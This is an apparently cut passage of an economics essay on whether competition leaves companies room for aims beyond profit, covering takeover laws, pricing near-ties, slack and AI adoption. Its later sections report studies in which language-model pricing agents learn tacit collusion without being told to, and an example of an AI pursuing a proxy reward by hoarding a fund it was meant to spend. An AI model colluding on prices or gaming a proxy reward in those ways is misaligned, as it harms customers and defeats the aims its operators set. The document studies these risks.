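A more direct test is to reduce the pressure on managers and see what they do. Some of that pressure comes from the threat of a hostile takeover, after which managers can lose their jobs. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 US states passed "business combination" laws that made such takeovers harder. Under these laws, an outsider who bought a large stake without the board's approval had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its major assets. Many buyers had relied on selling assets to finance their takeovers.

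Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study what managers do when they have less to fear from takeovers. Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were, so Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare two factories in New York, one owned by a Delaware company and the other by a California company, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both factories faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company's managers were newly protected. The full data set contained 224,188 yearly records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

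Protected companies raised production workers' wages by about 1 per cent and white-collar wages by about 4 per cent. They closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, so their overall size did not change measurably. Productivity fell, and the return on capital fell by nearly 1 per cent. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that many managers preferred a quiet life to building empires, and would pay for good relations with their workers and to put off difficult decisions. Their earlier study of whole companies, *Is There Discretion in Wage Setting?*, found that annual wages rose by 1 to 2 per cent, or about $500.

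These results are better evidence of discretion than CSR ratings are, because the managers' choices seem to have lowered profits. The laws did not remove any competitors, so the companies must already have had some slack. The laws let managers use slack that would otherwise have gone to shareholders to benefit workers and make their own lives easier. But a board whose shareholders already supported its mission would have gained little from such a law.

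Later researchers have questioned whether the laws changed managers' behaviour at all. Companies already had a stronger defence called a poison pill, which gives other shareholders rights that dilute a hostile buyer's stake. Delaware's courts upheld poison pills in 1985, and a board can adopt one in a day, so Delaware companies may have been safe from most hostile takeovers before the state passed its 1988 law.

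Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, found that accounting for companies' other defences and for major court rulings often changed the results of earlier studies, though some effects remained. Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, pointed out that because states passed their antitakeover laws in different years, the usual statistical method sometimes compares companies under a new law with companies under an older one. If the older law's effects are still growing, the comparison can hide or distort those of the new law. Using methods that avoid this problem, Baker found little evidence that the laws consistently changed what companies did. He kept this conclusion in a November 2025 version of the paper, *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*.

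Baker tested outcomes from company accounts, such as debt and return on assets, and did not repeat Bertrand and Mullainathan's analysis of wages at individual plants. His results weaken the case that these laws gave managers more freedom, but they do not show that managers lacked freedom, because poison pills may have already given it to them.

Protection from shareholders may also matter less when a company has strong rivals. Giroud and Mueller, in *Corporate Governance, Product Market Competition, and Equity Prices*, compared companies with strong and weak governance, meaning the arrangements that hold managers to shareholders' interests. Those with weak governance had lower share returns, operating performance and labour productivity, and made more acquisitions that destroyed value, but only in industries with little competition.

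This fits the moderate view that managers have more choice when competition leaves their company more slack. It is not conclusive, because companies choose many of their own governance rules, and those with weak rules may have other problems. In competitive industries, the worst-run companies may have failed before they could affect the results. Many of the departures from profit that Giroud and Mueller found were waste, such as bad acquisitions. A company that can afford to waste money could probably afford a costly mission, but these results do not show how many managers would choose one.

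### Misconduct under competition

Competition may also make it harder for a company to refuse to do something profitable that its managers think is wrong. Ding and colleagues describe a 2004 argument by the economist Andrei Shleifer that competition can spread unethical conduct. If some companies hire children to cut costs, their rivals may have to do the same or go out of business.

Suppose several toy makers each earn $2 more per toy than they need to survive, and one of them saves $3 per toy by using child labour. If it cuts its price by $3, the others can match only $2 of the cut. Even if every owner thinks child labour is wrong, those who refuse to use it will lose their customers. If the saving were only $1, they could match the price without using child labour.

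Flammer's results cannot show whether this happens, because she counted companies' strengths but not their misconduct. Luth and Schepker found more harmful conduct in industries with plentiful resources, where pressure to survive should be weaker. This suggests that such pressure is not the only cause of harmful conduct.

Flammer also cites research suggesting that countries more open to trade may have less child labour. But besides affecting competition between employers, trade can raise parents' incomes, so that fewer families need their children to work. Child labour could then fall in a country overall even while competition pushed companies in some industries to use more of it.

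## Why the aim of profit leaves strategy open

Even if competition forced every company to pursue only profit, the board of the hearing-aid company would still have to decide what to charge, where to sell and whom to hire. If several plans would earn about the same, the board cannot choose between them on profit alone. This is called underdetermination, which means that an objective is compatible with several courses of action. It can also arise when nobody knows which plan will earn most, when the answer depends on how far ahead the board looks, or when a market has room for several profitable positions.

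In *Organizational Structure, Environment and Performance*, Child (1972) argued that theories explaining the structure of organisations mainly by economic constraints left out politics, because the people who hold power in an organisation decide what it will do. Their "strategic choice" includes changing the organisation's environment and choosing the standards for judging its performance. The hearing-aid board, for example, could persuade people with mild hearing loss to start buying devices, and could judge its success by market share or by return on capital. How much freedom the board has depends on how much profit it would lose by choosing differently.

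### Near-ties

A monopolist that sells 100 − p units at a price of p and pays 40 to make each one earns a profit of (p − 40)(100 − p). Profit is highest at a price of 70, where it is 900. At any other price it is 900 − (p − 70)². A price 5 per cent above 70 loses about 1.4 per cent of the profit, and a price 10 per cent above loses about 5.4 per cent. Just above the best price, the extra margin on each unit almost makes up for the lost sales.

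Any price from 67 to 73 earns at least 99 per cent of the maximum profit. A manager who cannot estimate demand accurately enough to tell these prices apart can choose any of them without knowingly giving up profit.

Now suppose two companies sell similar products. If both charge p, each sells 100 − p units. If one charges more than the other, it loses a further s sales for every 1 of the difference, so a higher s means the products are closer substitutes. When each company sets its most profitable price given the other's, both charge 40 + 60/(2 + s). The table shows what one company loses if it then raises its price and its rival does not.

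| Sales lost per 1 of price difference (s) | Price | Profit per company | Loss from charging 5% more | Loss from charging 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 900 | 1.4% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 50 | 500 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 10 | 45 | 275 | 20% | 81% |
| 28 | 42 | 116 | 100% | 100% |

As long as a company still sells something, moving its price by d from the best price loses it (d/m)² of its profit, where m is the margin on each unit at the best price. A company that moves its price by a tenth of that margin therefore loses 1 per cent of its profit. A tenth of the margin is 3 in either direction for the monopolist, but only 0.2 when s is 28.

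As products become interchangeable, companies thus lose the choice between prices that would earn nearly the same profit, but other choices can still make little difference to profit. For example, two companies that sell identical devices at the same price might build their factories in different towns if costs there are similar.

### Uncertainty and time

Managers often cannot tell whether two plans would be equally profitable. As Alchian pointed out, each plan has a range of possible outcomes, so the aim of maximising profit may not determine which plan to choose. Two boards with the same aim and the same information can reasonably choose different plans.

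They can also disagree about how much future profit is worth today. Suppose the hearing-aid company can spend the same sum on advertising, which would bring in $30 million after one year, or on training technicians, which would bring in $40 million after five. If the board discounts future money at 5 per cent a year, the training is worth $31.3 million today and the advertising $28.6 million. At 10 per cent, the training is worth $24.8 million and the advertising $27.3 million. The two plans are worth the same at about 7.5 per cent.

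Investors limit this choice, because a company much more patient than they are may have trouble raising money. But the return they require should depend on how risky the plan is, and managers have to estimate that risk too.

### Several stable positions

Companies may also settle into different ways of doing business, each hard to improve by small steps. Levinthal (1997), in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, modelled this with a landscape in which each point is a combination of decisions and its height is how well an organisation with that combination performs. When the value of one decision depends on the others, the landscape is rugged and can have many peaks. An organisation that makes small changes and keeps the ones that help will climb to a nearby peak and stop.

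Suppose the hearing-aid company must decide whether to sell through pharmacies instead of clinics, whether to make one standard model instead of fitting each device, and whether to charge a low price. Answering no to all three earns $10 million a year, and answering yes to all three earns $11 million. Any mix of yes and no earns $7 million, because pharmacies cannot fit devices individually and clinics cannot cover their costs at low prices.

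A company that starts with one yes can raise its profit only by changing it to a no, so it ends up in clinics earning $10 million. A company that starts with two yeses can raise its profit only by adding the third, so it ends up in pharmacies earning $11 million. After that, no single change would raise either company's profit. Both companies sought profit, but they now serve different patients because they started with different choices.

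Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) point out that the peak a company reaches may be much lower than the highest one. Whether companies on lower peaks survive depends on competition. The clinic company is safe while it covers its costs, but it may no longer cover them if the pharmacy company expands and takes its patients.

Companies may also find it hard to move to another peak later. Levinthal found that tightly coupled organisations, whose parts depend heavily on one another, often fail when their environment changes, and those that survive have usually reorganised. Loosely coupled organisations can adapt gradually. A founder may therefore have a wide choice of positions that later managers lack.

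### The business judgment rule

Shareholders can sue directors who they think are neglecting profit, but in the United States they rarely win. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess directors' decisions about what is good for the company unless there is fraud, illegality or a financial conflict of interest.

In *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, Elhauge (2005) describes a suit against the directors of the company that owned the Chicago Cubs baseball team. The company's main shareholder, Mr Wrigley, refused to install lights for night games. The complaint alleged that every other team had installed them to raise revenue, and that Wrigley had admitted he did not care whether the Cubs would benefit financially. He thought baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. In 1968 an Illinois court rejected the suit because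 a worse neighbourhood might eventually hurt attendance or the value of the property. The court did not ask whether that was likely, or whether it was Wrigley's real reason.

Elhauge argues that American managers have never had an enforceable duty to maximise profit, because courts cannot tell which decision would do so. Even if a baseball team would have profited from installing stadium lights, a judge could not know whether it would have profited more from hiring a new relief pitcher. A court that tried to enforce such a duty would be running the business, probably worse than its managers. So any workable system that lets managers pursue profit also lets them sacrifice some of it.

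This freedom can even be profitable. Workers may learn skills useful to only one company if they trust its managers not to cut their pay afterwards. A manager who had to take every profitable opportunity could not earn that trust.

People who believe in a duty to maximise profit often cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, a 1919 case in which a Michigan court ordered the company to pay larger dividends. Elhauge replies that the court let Henry Ford go ahead with an expansion meant to create jobs and cut prices, although it had "no doubt" that philanthropy had influenced the plan. Elhauge thinks the court probably objected to withholding the dividends because that could have helped Henry Ford buy out other shareholders cheaply.

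Other lawyers give profit a larger place. Leo Strine, then head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, warned in an essay based on a 2011 lecture that society endangers the public interest when it is not realistic about the role of for-profit companies. Donohue, in *Comment on Elhauge*, says the dominant view among scholars of law and economics is that managers have a duty to pursue profit but courts cannot enforce it in practice. A well-advised manager can protect almost any decision by giving the right reasons. Magee (2022) thinks the business judgment rule could also protect companies that have promised to serve workers and communities as well as shareholders, but that courts might start enforcing shareholders' claims if companies went as far as some have promised.

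The business judgment rule protects directors from lawsuits, but not from competitors. It also gives less protection when control of a company is being sold, because directors then have a duty to maximise profit.

### Whether choosing means is choosing ends

Equally profitable plans can differ in whom they employ, harm and serve, so a board choosing among them may be choosing more than a means to profit. The monopolist earns 891 whether it sells 33 units at a price of 67 or 27 units at a price of 73. Consumer surplus is about 545 at the lower price and 365 at the higher one. A board could therefore choose 67 because it cares about affordable hearing, or 73 because it cares about exclusivity.

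These boards have different ends besides profit, and the difference affects other people, but each board ranks profit first. Elhauge imagines a timber company that could earn far more by clear-cutting its forests. If competition really forces the company to maximise profit, its directors cannot spare the forests, however much they care about them. The aim of profit leaves a board free to pursue other ends only when they cost little or when nobody can tell what they cost.

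Even when different prices would earn about the same profit, the company may not choose between them deliberately. It may keep last year's price out of habit or accept the first price its AI system suggests. In the second case, the system's training or default settings may determine who can afford a hearing aid.

### What better prediction would change

An AI system that forecasts demand more accurately can break near-ties. If the monopolist can estimate its profit only to within 5 per cent, prices from about 63 to 77 look equally good. Reducing the error to 1 per cent narrows the range to between 67 and 73. But because profit is so flat near its maximum, reducing the error a hundredfold, from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent, narrows the range only tenfold, to between 69.3 and 70.7.

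Better forecasts of demand would not settle how far ahead a company should plan. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a 2026 journal issue, predicts that companies will first hand over the strategic decisions on which AI's performance is easiest to measure. This could favour short-term planning, since a company can check a forecast of next month's sales much sooner than a ten-year plan.

Researchers also disagree about how far AI can reduce uncertainty. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes work by Townsend and colleagues, who argue that AI predicts poorly in radically new conditions, and by Ramoglou and colleagues, who argue that AI can help entrepreneurs see possibilities they would otherwise miss.

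AI could also help a company find strategies it would not reach by small steps. In the example with three decisions, a system that evaluated all eight combinations would advise the clinic company to change all three decisions at once and move into pharmacies. If every company took that advice, they would become closer substitutes and their margins would fall. Clinics might then be more profitable than pharmacies, so a good adviser would sometimes advise a company to differ from its rivals.

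More accurate forecasts might weaken managers' legal protection too. Managers would find it harder to claim that an expensive decision will eventually pay off when the company's own forecast shows that it won't. Elhauge describes a similar problem in the 1980s, when takeover bidders offered prices so high that managers could not plausibly claim they would earn more for shareholders in the long run. State courts and legislatures responded by making managers' freedom to sacrifice profit more explicit.

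### Whether AI advice makes companies more alike

Researchers led by Esade Business School tested whether AI systems adapt their advice to a company's situation (Rogelberg, 2026, *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*). They asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, to choose between two strategies in 15,000 simulations. One choice was whether to use technology to replace workers or to help them. The models usually favoured the same strategy whatever the company's circumstances, often even when the researchers reworded the question.

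The models tended to favour helping workers and planning for the long term, perhaps because people write about these approvingly. Companies that followed such advice would become more alike, but they would not necessarily care less about goals other than profit. When two strategies were equally profitable, AI advice would favour workers without any board having chosen that. However, the test only asked the models to choose between a fashionable option and an unfashionable one, and a company seeking real advice can give much more detail.

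Using a different supplier's model may not help much. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarises research showing that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, and suggests that overlapping training data and similar training methods are among the causes. But models behave differently in some tasks. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studied simulated markets in which four sellers used AI to set prices. When two of the four used GPT models, prices never converged. When sellers used a mixture of the other three models, prices converged as reliably as when every seller used the same one.

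*Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026) describes a study by Cheng and Gao of 291,314 launches on Product Hunt, a website for presenting new products. After ChatGPT's release, the share of distinctive launches fell from 25 to 16 per cent. The fall was larger in categories where AI could more easily help people come up with ideas, which suggests that AI was part of the cause.

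The number of distinctive products may still have risen. Even with their share down from 25 to 16 per cent, there would be more of them if launches increased by more than about 56 per cent. Kim and Kang, who studied more than 160,000 launches on the same site, found that launches rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of people working alone. Some of the new similarity may have come from these newcomers rather than from existing companies changing their strategies.

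AI can also reduce differences within a company. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble. Lu and colleagues explain that without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, while with AI both groups proposed a mixture. This may well have improved their proposals, but it could leave managers with fewer distinct options.

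How much of the work people keep seems to affect how distinctive the results are. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025), AI working alone produced 100 campaigns that all scored 8 out of 10 for quality. These campaigns averaged 32 on a scale where lower scores meant greater similarity to the average campaign, while campaigns that people made with an ordinary AI assistant averaged 54.

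The timing of AI's help can matter too. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* describes a trial with 305 MBA students in which AI increased the number of strategies they considered. When students also used it to define the problem, their strategies became less focused, apparently because the AI's first description of the problem anchored their later thinking. This did not happen when they used AI only to generate and evaluate ideas.

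AI advice may also make a choice between nearly equal strategies feel settled. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports an experiment in which 976 managers worked on a plan for a start-up to reduce restaurants' food waste. Managers who used an AI system designed for strategy became more confident than those without AI, and raised their estimates of success by about 3 percentage points more. On average, experts did not rate their plans better, although the system improved the plans of experienced managers. Ordinary GPT-4o slightly improved the quality of plans.

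None of these studies measured whether established companies made more similar strategic decisions after taking AI advice. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) explored how this might happen, using a model of 100 firms that each made 48 yes-or-no decisions whose value depended on one another. When a firm could not improve by changing any single decision, it could learn from others. Copying the best firm it could see reduced the industry's diversity more than twice as much as choosing from a shared list of practices after checking how each would work in its own case.

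Industries with more diverse firms found better strategies under every condition that Almirall and Tucci tested. Making every firm adopt the most widely supported practice lowered performance, because a practice that suits one firm may not suit another. Firms that could judge practices for themselves did better, but their judgement did not help firms that couldn't.

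## Whether AI removes the slack that protects other aims

A company needs slack to pursue an aim that neither customers nor investors will pay for. Richard Cyert and James March, who proposed the idea of slack in 1963, described a firm as a coalition of people with competing goals, such as managers, workers and investors, who will leave if they get too little. Slack is what the firm has left after making the "payments required to maintain the coalition", as the management scholar Osamu Suzuki quotes them. AI could increase a company's slack by cutting its costs, but if it also cuts rivals' costs, competition could remove that slack.

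### What slack pays for

Suppose the hearing-aid company sells a basic device for $100. Making one costs at least $90, including the return its investors require, so the company has $10 of slack per device. It keeps $4 of that as extra profit and spends $6 on an aim that earns nothing, such as keeping its technicians on through a slow year, finishing every device by hand, running a laboratory whose discoveries it cannot sell, or buying parts from a more expensive supplier in its home town.

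Economists have often disapproved of such spending. In 1966 Harvey Leibenstein introduced the term X-inefficiency for the difference between what a firm spends on producing something and the least it could spend. The hearing-aid company spends $96 on each device when it could spend $90, so its X-inefficiency is $6 per device. The figure would be the same if poor management had wasted the $6.

Free cash flow is the cash left after a company has funded every project that should earn at least what investors could get elsewhere. In *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) suggested that managers would be tempted to waste this cash on expansion, and argued that debt restrains them because a company that misses its interest payments can go bankrupt. The same risk would restrain a board that wanted to spend the cash on a mission.

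The board does not always control the slack. In *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, Friedberg describes it as hidden reserves that let people escape the constraints management uses to align their work with the firm's objectives. The technicians may be taking extra care over each device without the board's knowledge. Slack also does not guarantee that anyone will use it well. Suzuki calls the findings "mixed and confusing" on whether it leads companies to do more research and development.

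### When every company cuts its costs

Slack can come from market power or inefficient rivals, either of which lets a company charge more than its minimum cost. It can also come from owners' weak monitoring of managers, which adds nothing to the $10 but lets managers decide how to spend money that owners would otherwise take as profit.

Suppose AI cuts the minimum cost of making a device from $90 to $60. The effect on slack depends on who else adopts AI and what happens to the price.

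| Situation | Price | Minimum cost | Slack | Left after spending $6 on the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | $90 | $10 | $4 |
| Only this company adopts AI | $100 | $60 | $40 | $34 |
| All adopt, and the price falls to $62 | $62 | $60 | $2 | −$4 |
| All adopt, and the price settles at $80 | $80 | $60 | $20 | $14 |

At a price of $62, the company can no longer pay for its aim, although it makes devices more cheaply than ever. Lower costs alone do not cause this, because if the price had fallen by $30, the same amount as the cost, slack would still be $10. The company has to give up its aim only if the price drops below $66, so AI must narrow the gap between price and cost as well as lower the cost.

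AI could narrow the gap by making it easier for customers to compare devices and switch, which would reduce market power. It could also narrow the gap by helping the worst-run companies most. The price may have been $100 because meeting demand required a badly run rival that broke even only at that price. If AI lets that rival break even at $62, it can charge $62, and the hearing-aid company has to match that price.

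AI may also change what an aim costs. If $18 of the $30 saving comes from wages for work that AI can now do, a company that keeps those workers without finding them other useful work gives up $18 per device. If it was already spending $6 on job security, that aim now costs $24. A sole adopter could afford this, but a company with $20 of slack could not. AI therefore makes job security and handwork more expensive to protect, but it might make research cheaper.

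Few companies seem to have faced this choice so far. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that employment reductions were rare among US firms, at 2 per cent. However, declines in employment were associated with using AI in business functions and with investing in it.

### Evidence on margins and prices

Early adopters seem to earn more. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score how far large US companies had adopted AI, based on their annual reports from 2016 to 2025. Outside the technology sector, a company's net profit margin was 12.6 percentage points higher when AI was a core part of its business than when it used little or none. At the pilot stage, its margin was 2.7 points lower, perhaps because it was paying for AI before seeing the benefits. Technology companies with deep adoption had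 margins about 5 points higher.

This pattern resembles the sole adopter's $40 of slack, but the evidence is weak. Only 19 companies outside the technology sector had reached the deepest level of adoption, and companies that were already doing well may have found AI easier to afford. Yu and colleagues found no clear difference in revenue per employee, which should rise if fewer people can produce the same goods. A higher margin also doesn't necessarily mean more slack. If the hearing-aid company used AI to find and eliminate its $6 of costly kindness, its margin would rise but its other aim would disappear.

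Any early advantage from AI may not last, because most large companies have yet to integrate it deeply. In 2025 only 11 per cent of the S&P 500 had done so, and about two-thirds of those were technology companies.

For now, the companies that use AI most are increasing their lead in usage. Capelouto (2026), in *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards*, reports OpenAI data on business customers' output tokens, the small units of text that its models produce. In January 2026, companies in the top tenth used 2.6 times as many tokens per user as the median company. By June, they used 8.3 times as many.

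Firms can use more AI without lowering their costs. *Firm Data on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 per cent of firms used AI but reported little effect on their productivity over the previous three years, although executives expected larger effects later. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) found that adopters were more productive, partly because they already had more skilled workers and better digital technology. Firms that were ahead before AI may therefore stay ahead even when everyone has it, and keep some of their slack.

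Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, used job advertisements to estimate how quickly US industries were adopting AI. Between 2010 and 2018, the largest company's share of sales rose about 8 percentage points more in industries where AI hiring grew one standard deviation more. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was close to zero.

Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which adopting AI has a fixed cost. Large companies adopt it first and win sales from smaller ones. As AI becomes cheaper, smaller companies adopt it too and win sales back. Concentration peaks in the model when about 15 per cent of firms use AI, and Firooz and colleagues put current US adoption at about 18 per cent. If they are right, the largest companies' share of sales should now start to fall.

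Firooz and colleagues found that mark-ups, by contrast, rose faster in industries with more growth in AI hiring, by about 5 per cent in the earlier period and 4 per cent in the later one. But they measured mark-ups by comparing sales with direct production costs, which may leave out much of what a company spends on software and engineers. A company that replaced $20 of factory labour with $20 of software would then have a higher mark-up but no more slack.

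Prices may also be falling. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, by Highfill and Samuels, found that industries using more AI charged lower prices, partly because of lower labour and materials costs. Prices can fall while mark-ups rise if costs fall even further, as in the example where the price settles at $80. Together, the two studies make that outcome more plausible than a fall to $62, but they use different data and show only correlations. Babina (2026) also warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that different measures of AI activity can lead to different conclusions.

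Companies that sell AI may gain more slack than companies that use it. *Competition in the age of AI*, an OECD paper, found that adopting non-generative AI was not associated with significant increases in market power, but AI patenting was associated with faster growth in mark-ups, particularly in information and communication technology.

AI might also create slack without cutting costs. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US executives and found that the gains from AI seemed to come mainly from innovation and demand. If AI helped the hearing-aid company design a better device, customers might pay $130 for it while it still cost $90 to make. The company would have $40 of slack per device until rivals offered something as good.

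### High prices without an agreement

The software that sets the price may determine whether it settles near $62 or $80. Suppose the hearing-aid company and one rival each have costs of $60 and share 100 customers equally. At $80, each earns $1,000 a month. If one cuts its price to $79 and wins every customer, it earns $1,900 that month. The other retaliates, and from then on both charge $62 and earn $100 a month.

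Undercutting pays only if a company values a dollar next month at less than 50 cents today. With five sellers, the threshold rises to about 81 cents, because each seller has more customers to win. When undercutting doesn't pay, sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to, which economists call tacit collusion. Software that checks rivals' prices every hour could make undercutting less attractive, because rivals would retaliate sooner.

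In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs could learn through trial and error to charge more than the competitive price. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues found that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, also did this without being told to collude, and that rewording the instructions did not stop it.

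Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when the sellers differ. They used the open-source model DeepSeek-R1 and told some sellers to maximise long-term profit and others to focus on the short term. Each seller saw its own prices, sales and profits, but had to work out how customers would respond.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
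|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two sellers with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Two short-sighted sellers charged roughly the competitive price. Differences in model size hardly mattered. When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger led and the smaller followed, with prices 21 per cent above the competitive level.

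How a company connects the model to the market can also matter. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods whose customers all buy from the cheapest. Most conventional pricing programs eventually drove prices close to cost. LLMs that saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high when they competed against each other. LLMs that saw only summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally updated the odds of charging each price, moved towards competitive prices.

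Evidence from real markets is thinner. Keppo and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues, who found that pricing algorithms raised margins only when all local competitors used them. Firooz and colleagues describe work by Adams and colleagues in which companies that adopted AI pricing, especially large ones, grew faster and had higher mark-ups.

Tacit collusion could preserve slack for some aims but not others. If the hearing-aid company cuts its price from $80 to $74 to make devices more affordable, its rival's software may retaliate with a price war. Customers would get cheap devices, but the company would have almost nothing left for any other purpose. It could more safely keep charging $80 and spend the money on a laboratory, or on free devices for people who could never have bought one.

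### What owners can see

AI may also change who decides how to spend a company's slack. Owners who suspected that the hearing-aid company was overspending might once have paid accountants to go through its purchases. An AI system could compare every invoice with market prices and quickly find the expensive supplier in the company's home town. Owners would then gain what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over that spending.

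Closer supervision of managers began well before today's AI. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, credits Jensen with helping to make the governance of American firms more efficient. AI could extend that supervision to small decisions that were never worth an owner's time. Owners could then easily spot higher wages like those Bertrand and Mullainathan found at companies protected from takeovers.

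Better monitoring need not reduce a company's total slack. If a foundation owns the hearing-aid company, AI could help it check that managers spend money on affordable devices instead of on themselves. A board could use the same tools to find out how much time its technicians spend on fine finishing, and then decide whether to pay for it. Monitoring takes discretion away from people who could pursue their aims only because nobody was checking, and these may include the whole board if shareholders want only returns.

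Managers can use AI too, and could have it write a convincing business case for a project they favour for other reasons. They also still decide much of what outside shareholders see. Owners would gain most where they have access to the company's records, as a parent company or a private equity fund usually does.

### Who holds the gains

An optimist could reply that AI will make the economy productive enough to provide more money for every aim. *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Kevin Warsh expect an AI productivity boom to make America richer. Even if competition leaves companies with little slack, somebody receives the savings. When the price of a hearing aid falls from $100 to $62, the customer has $38 more to spend.

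Customers could pay for the aims that companies can no longer afford. If enough of them will pay $6 extra for a hand-finished device, finishing by hand becomes profitable and needs no slack. This works less well for aims that customers cannot see, and for devices given free to people who cannot pay. Someone else, such as a charity or a government, would have to pay for those.

So far, a large share of income has gone to companies. Tully (2026) reports in *Corporate profits just hit roughly 13.5% of GDP, twice the historic average* that US corporate profits reached 13.37 per cent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. They were mostly between 6 and 7 per cent from 1945 to 2003, and averaged around 11 per cent from 2010 to mid-2025. Roytburg reports that workers' share of income had fallen to 52.8 per cent by the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947.

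These figures are evidence against the idea that competition has already removed slack across the economy, but AI explains only part of them. Tully also points to the Iran war, which raised energy producers' profits. The economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the high margins largely came before the AI boom, from older automation, cost control and investment.

The gains are also very uneven. Phillips (2026), in *A golden age of corporate profits*, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that ten companies would provide more than two-thirds of the growth in S&P 500 earnings in the third quarter of 2026. The chip companies Nvidia and Micron would provide more than a third. Dean Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, calculates that profits from computers and electronic products rose 303 per cent between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026.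 Food processors' profits rose 47.5 per cent, less than GDP, which rose 53.5 per cent. A food company cannot use Nvidia's profits to keep an old factory open for the sake of its town.

The companies with the largest profits may not be free to spend them as they choose either. Yu and colleagues describe leading technology companies racing to build AI infrastructure, and report that Google expected to roughly double its capital spending in 2026. If a company has to build data centres to keep its customers, the money it spends on them isn't slack that it could use for other aims.

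High profits may not last. Tully expects workers to demand a larger share and competitors to enter the most profitable markets. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, for example, are designing their own chips so they can buy fewer from Nvidia. If this continues, some of the chip makers' slack will pass to their customers.

Investors may claim the rest of the profit before any board can spend it. Tully reports that market strategists expect profits to rise another 25 per cent by the end of 2027. People who buy shares at prices based on that forecast need the extra profit to earn an ordinary return. If a board spent it on another aim, the company could stay in business, but its share price would probably fall and shareholders might replace the board.

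## What is lost when human goals become measurable targets

A company that can afford an aim other than profit still has to turn that aim into something its staff and AI systems can act on. It often uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. A proxy tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to raise it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Armies that measured their progress by counting enemy dead had this problem, and so do schools that teach to the test. If an AI system pursues a proxy very effectively, the company can lose its original aim without any competitor forcing it to.

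### From an aim to a machine's behaviour

Suppose the board of the hearing-aid company wants people with hearing loss to be able to follow conversations again. Part of this aim can be lost each time the company makes it more precise.

| Step | At the hearing-aid company | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Written goal | Make hearing aids affordable | Fitting, repairs and help with getting used to a device |
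| Proxy | Number of devices sold for under $200 | Whether buyers wear them |
| Training signal | One point for each sale that the customer keeps for 30 days | Devices that end up in a drawer later |
| Behaviour | The AI sells spare devices to existing customers | New users, who take longer to persuade |

Even profit can be a poor measure of what a company's owners want. *What Do Shareholders Want?*, a study of how much weight firms should give to consumers, asked a representative sample of people how they would vote on guidance to firms and found that only 7 per cent would vote for pure profit maximisation. The mathbabe blog post *profit as proxy for value* (2013) describes how people come to overlook this kind of gap. They know a proxy's faults at first, but it works fairly well, and they slowly forget them.

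*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes three faults in proxies. A proxy can include the right things but weight them wrongly, for example by treating a low price as far more important than a good fit. It can use the wrong measure for the right concept, such as counting sales to measure use. Or it can cover too little, such as only customers in cities. The researchers trained AI agents on nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments. With some proxies, behaviour changed suddenly as the agents became more capable, so a proxy that works with today's system may fail with its replacement.

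A training signal that rewards a means can also keep the system from ever reaching the end. Suppose an AI manages a fund for free hearing aids, which takes 23 months to refill after the AI spends it. The company gives the AI 12 points for spending a full fund on hearing aids and, to encourage saving, 1 point for each month the fund stays full. Spending the fund whenever it fills earns 12 points every 24 months, or half a point a month. Never spending it earns a whole point a month, so the AI keeps the money. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a slight reward for a means can have this effect if reaching the end sets the agent back for long enough.

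A company can give its AI an instruction instead of a reward. The AI then has to fill in whatever the instruction leaves out, and its earlier training will influence how it does so.

### One measured task and one unmeasured task

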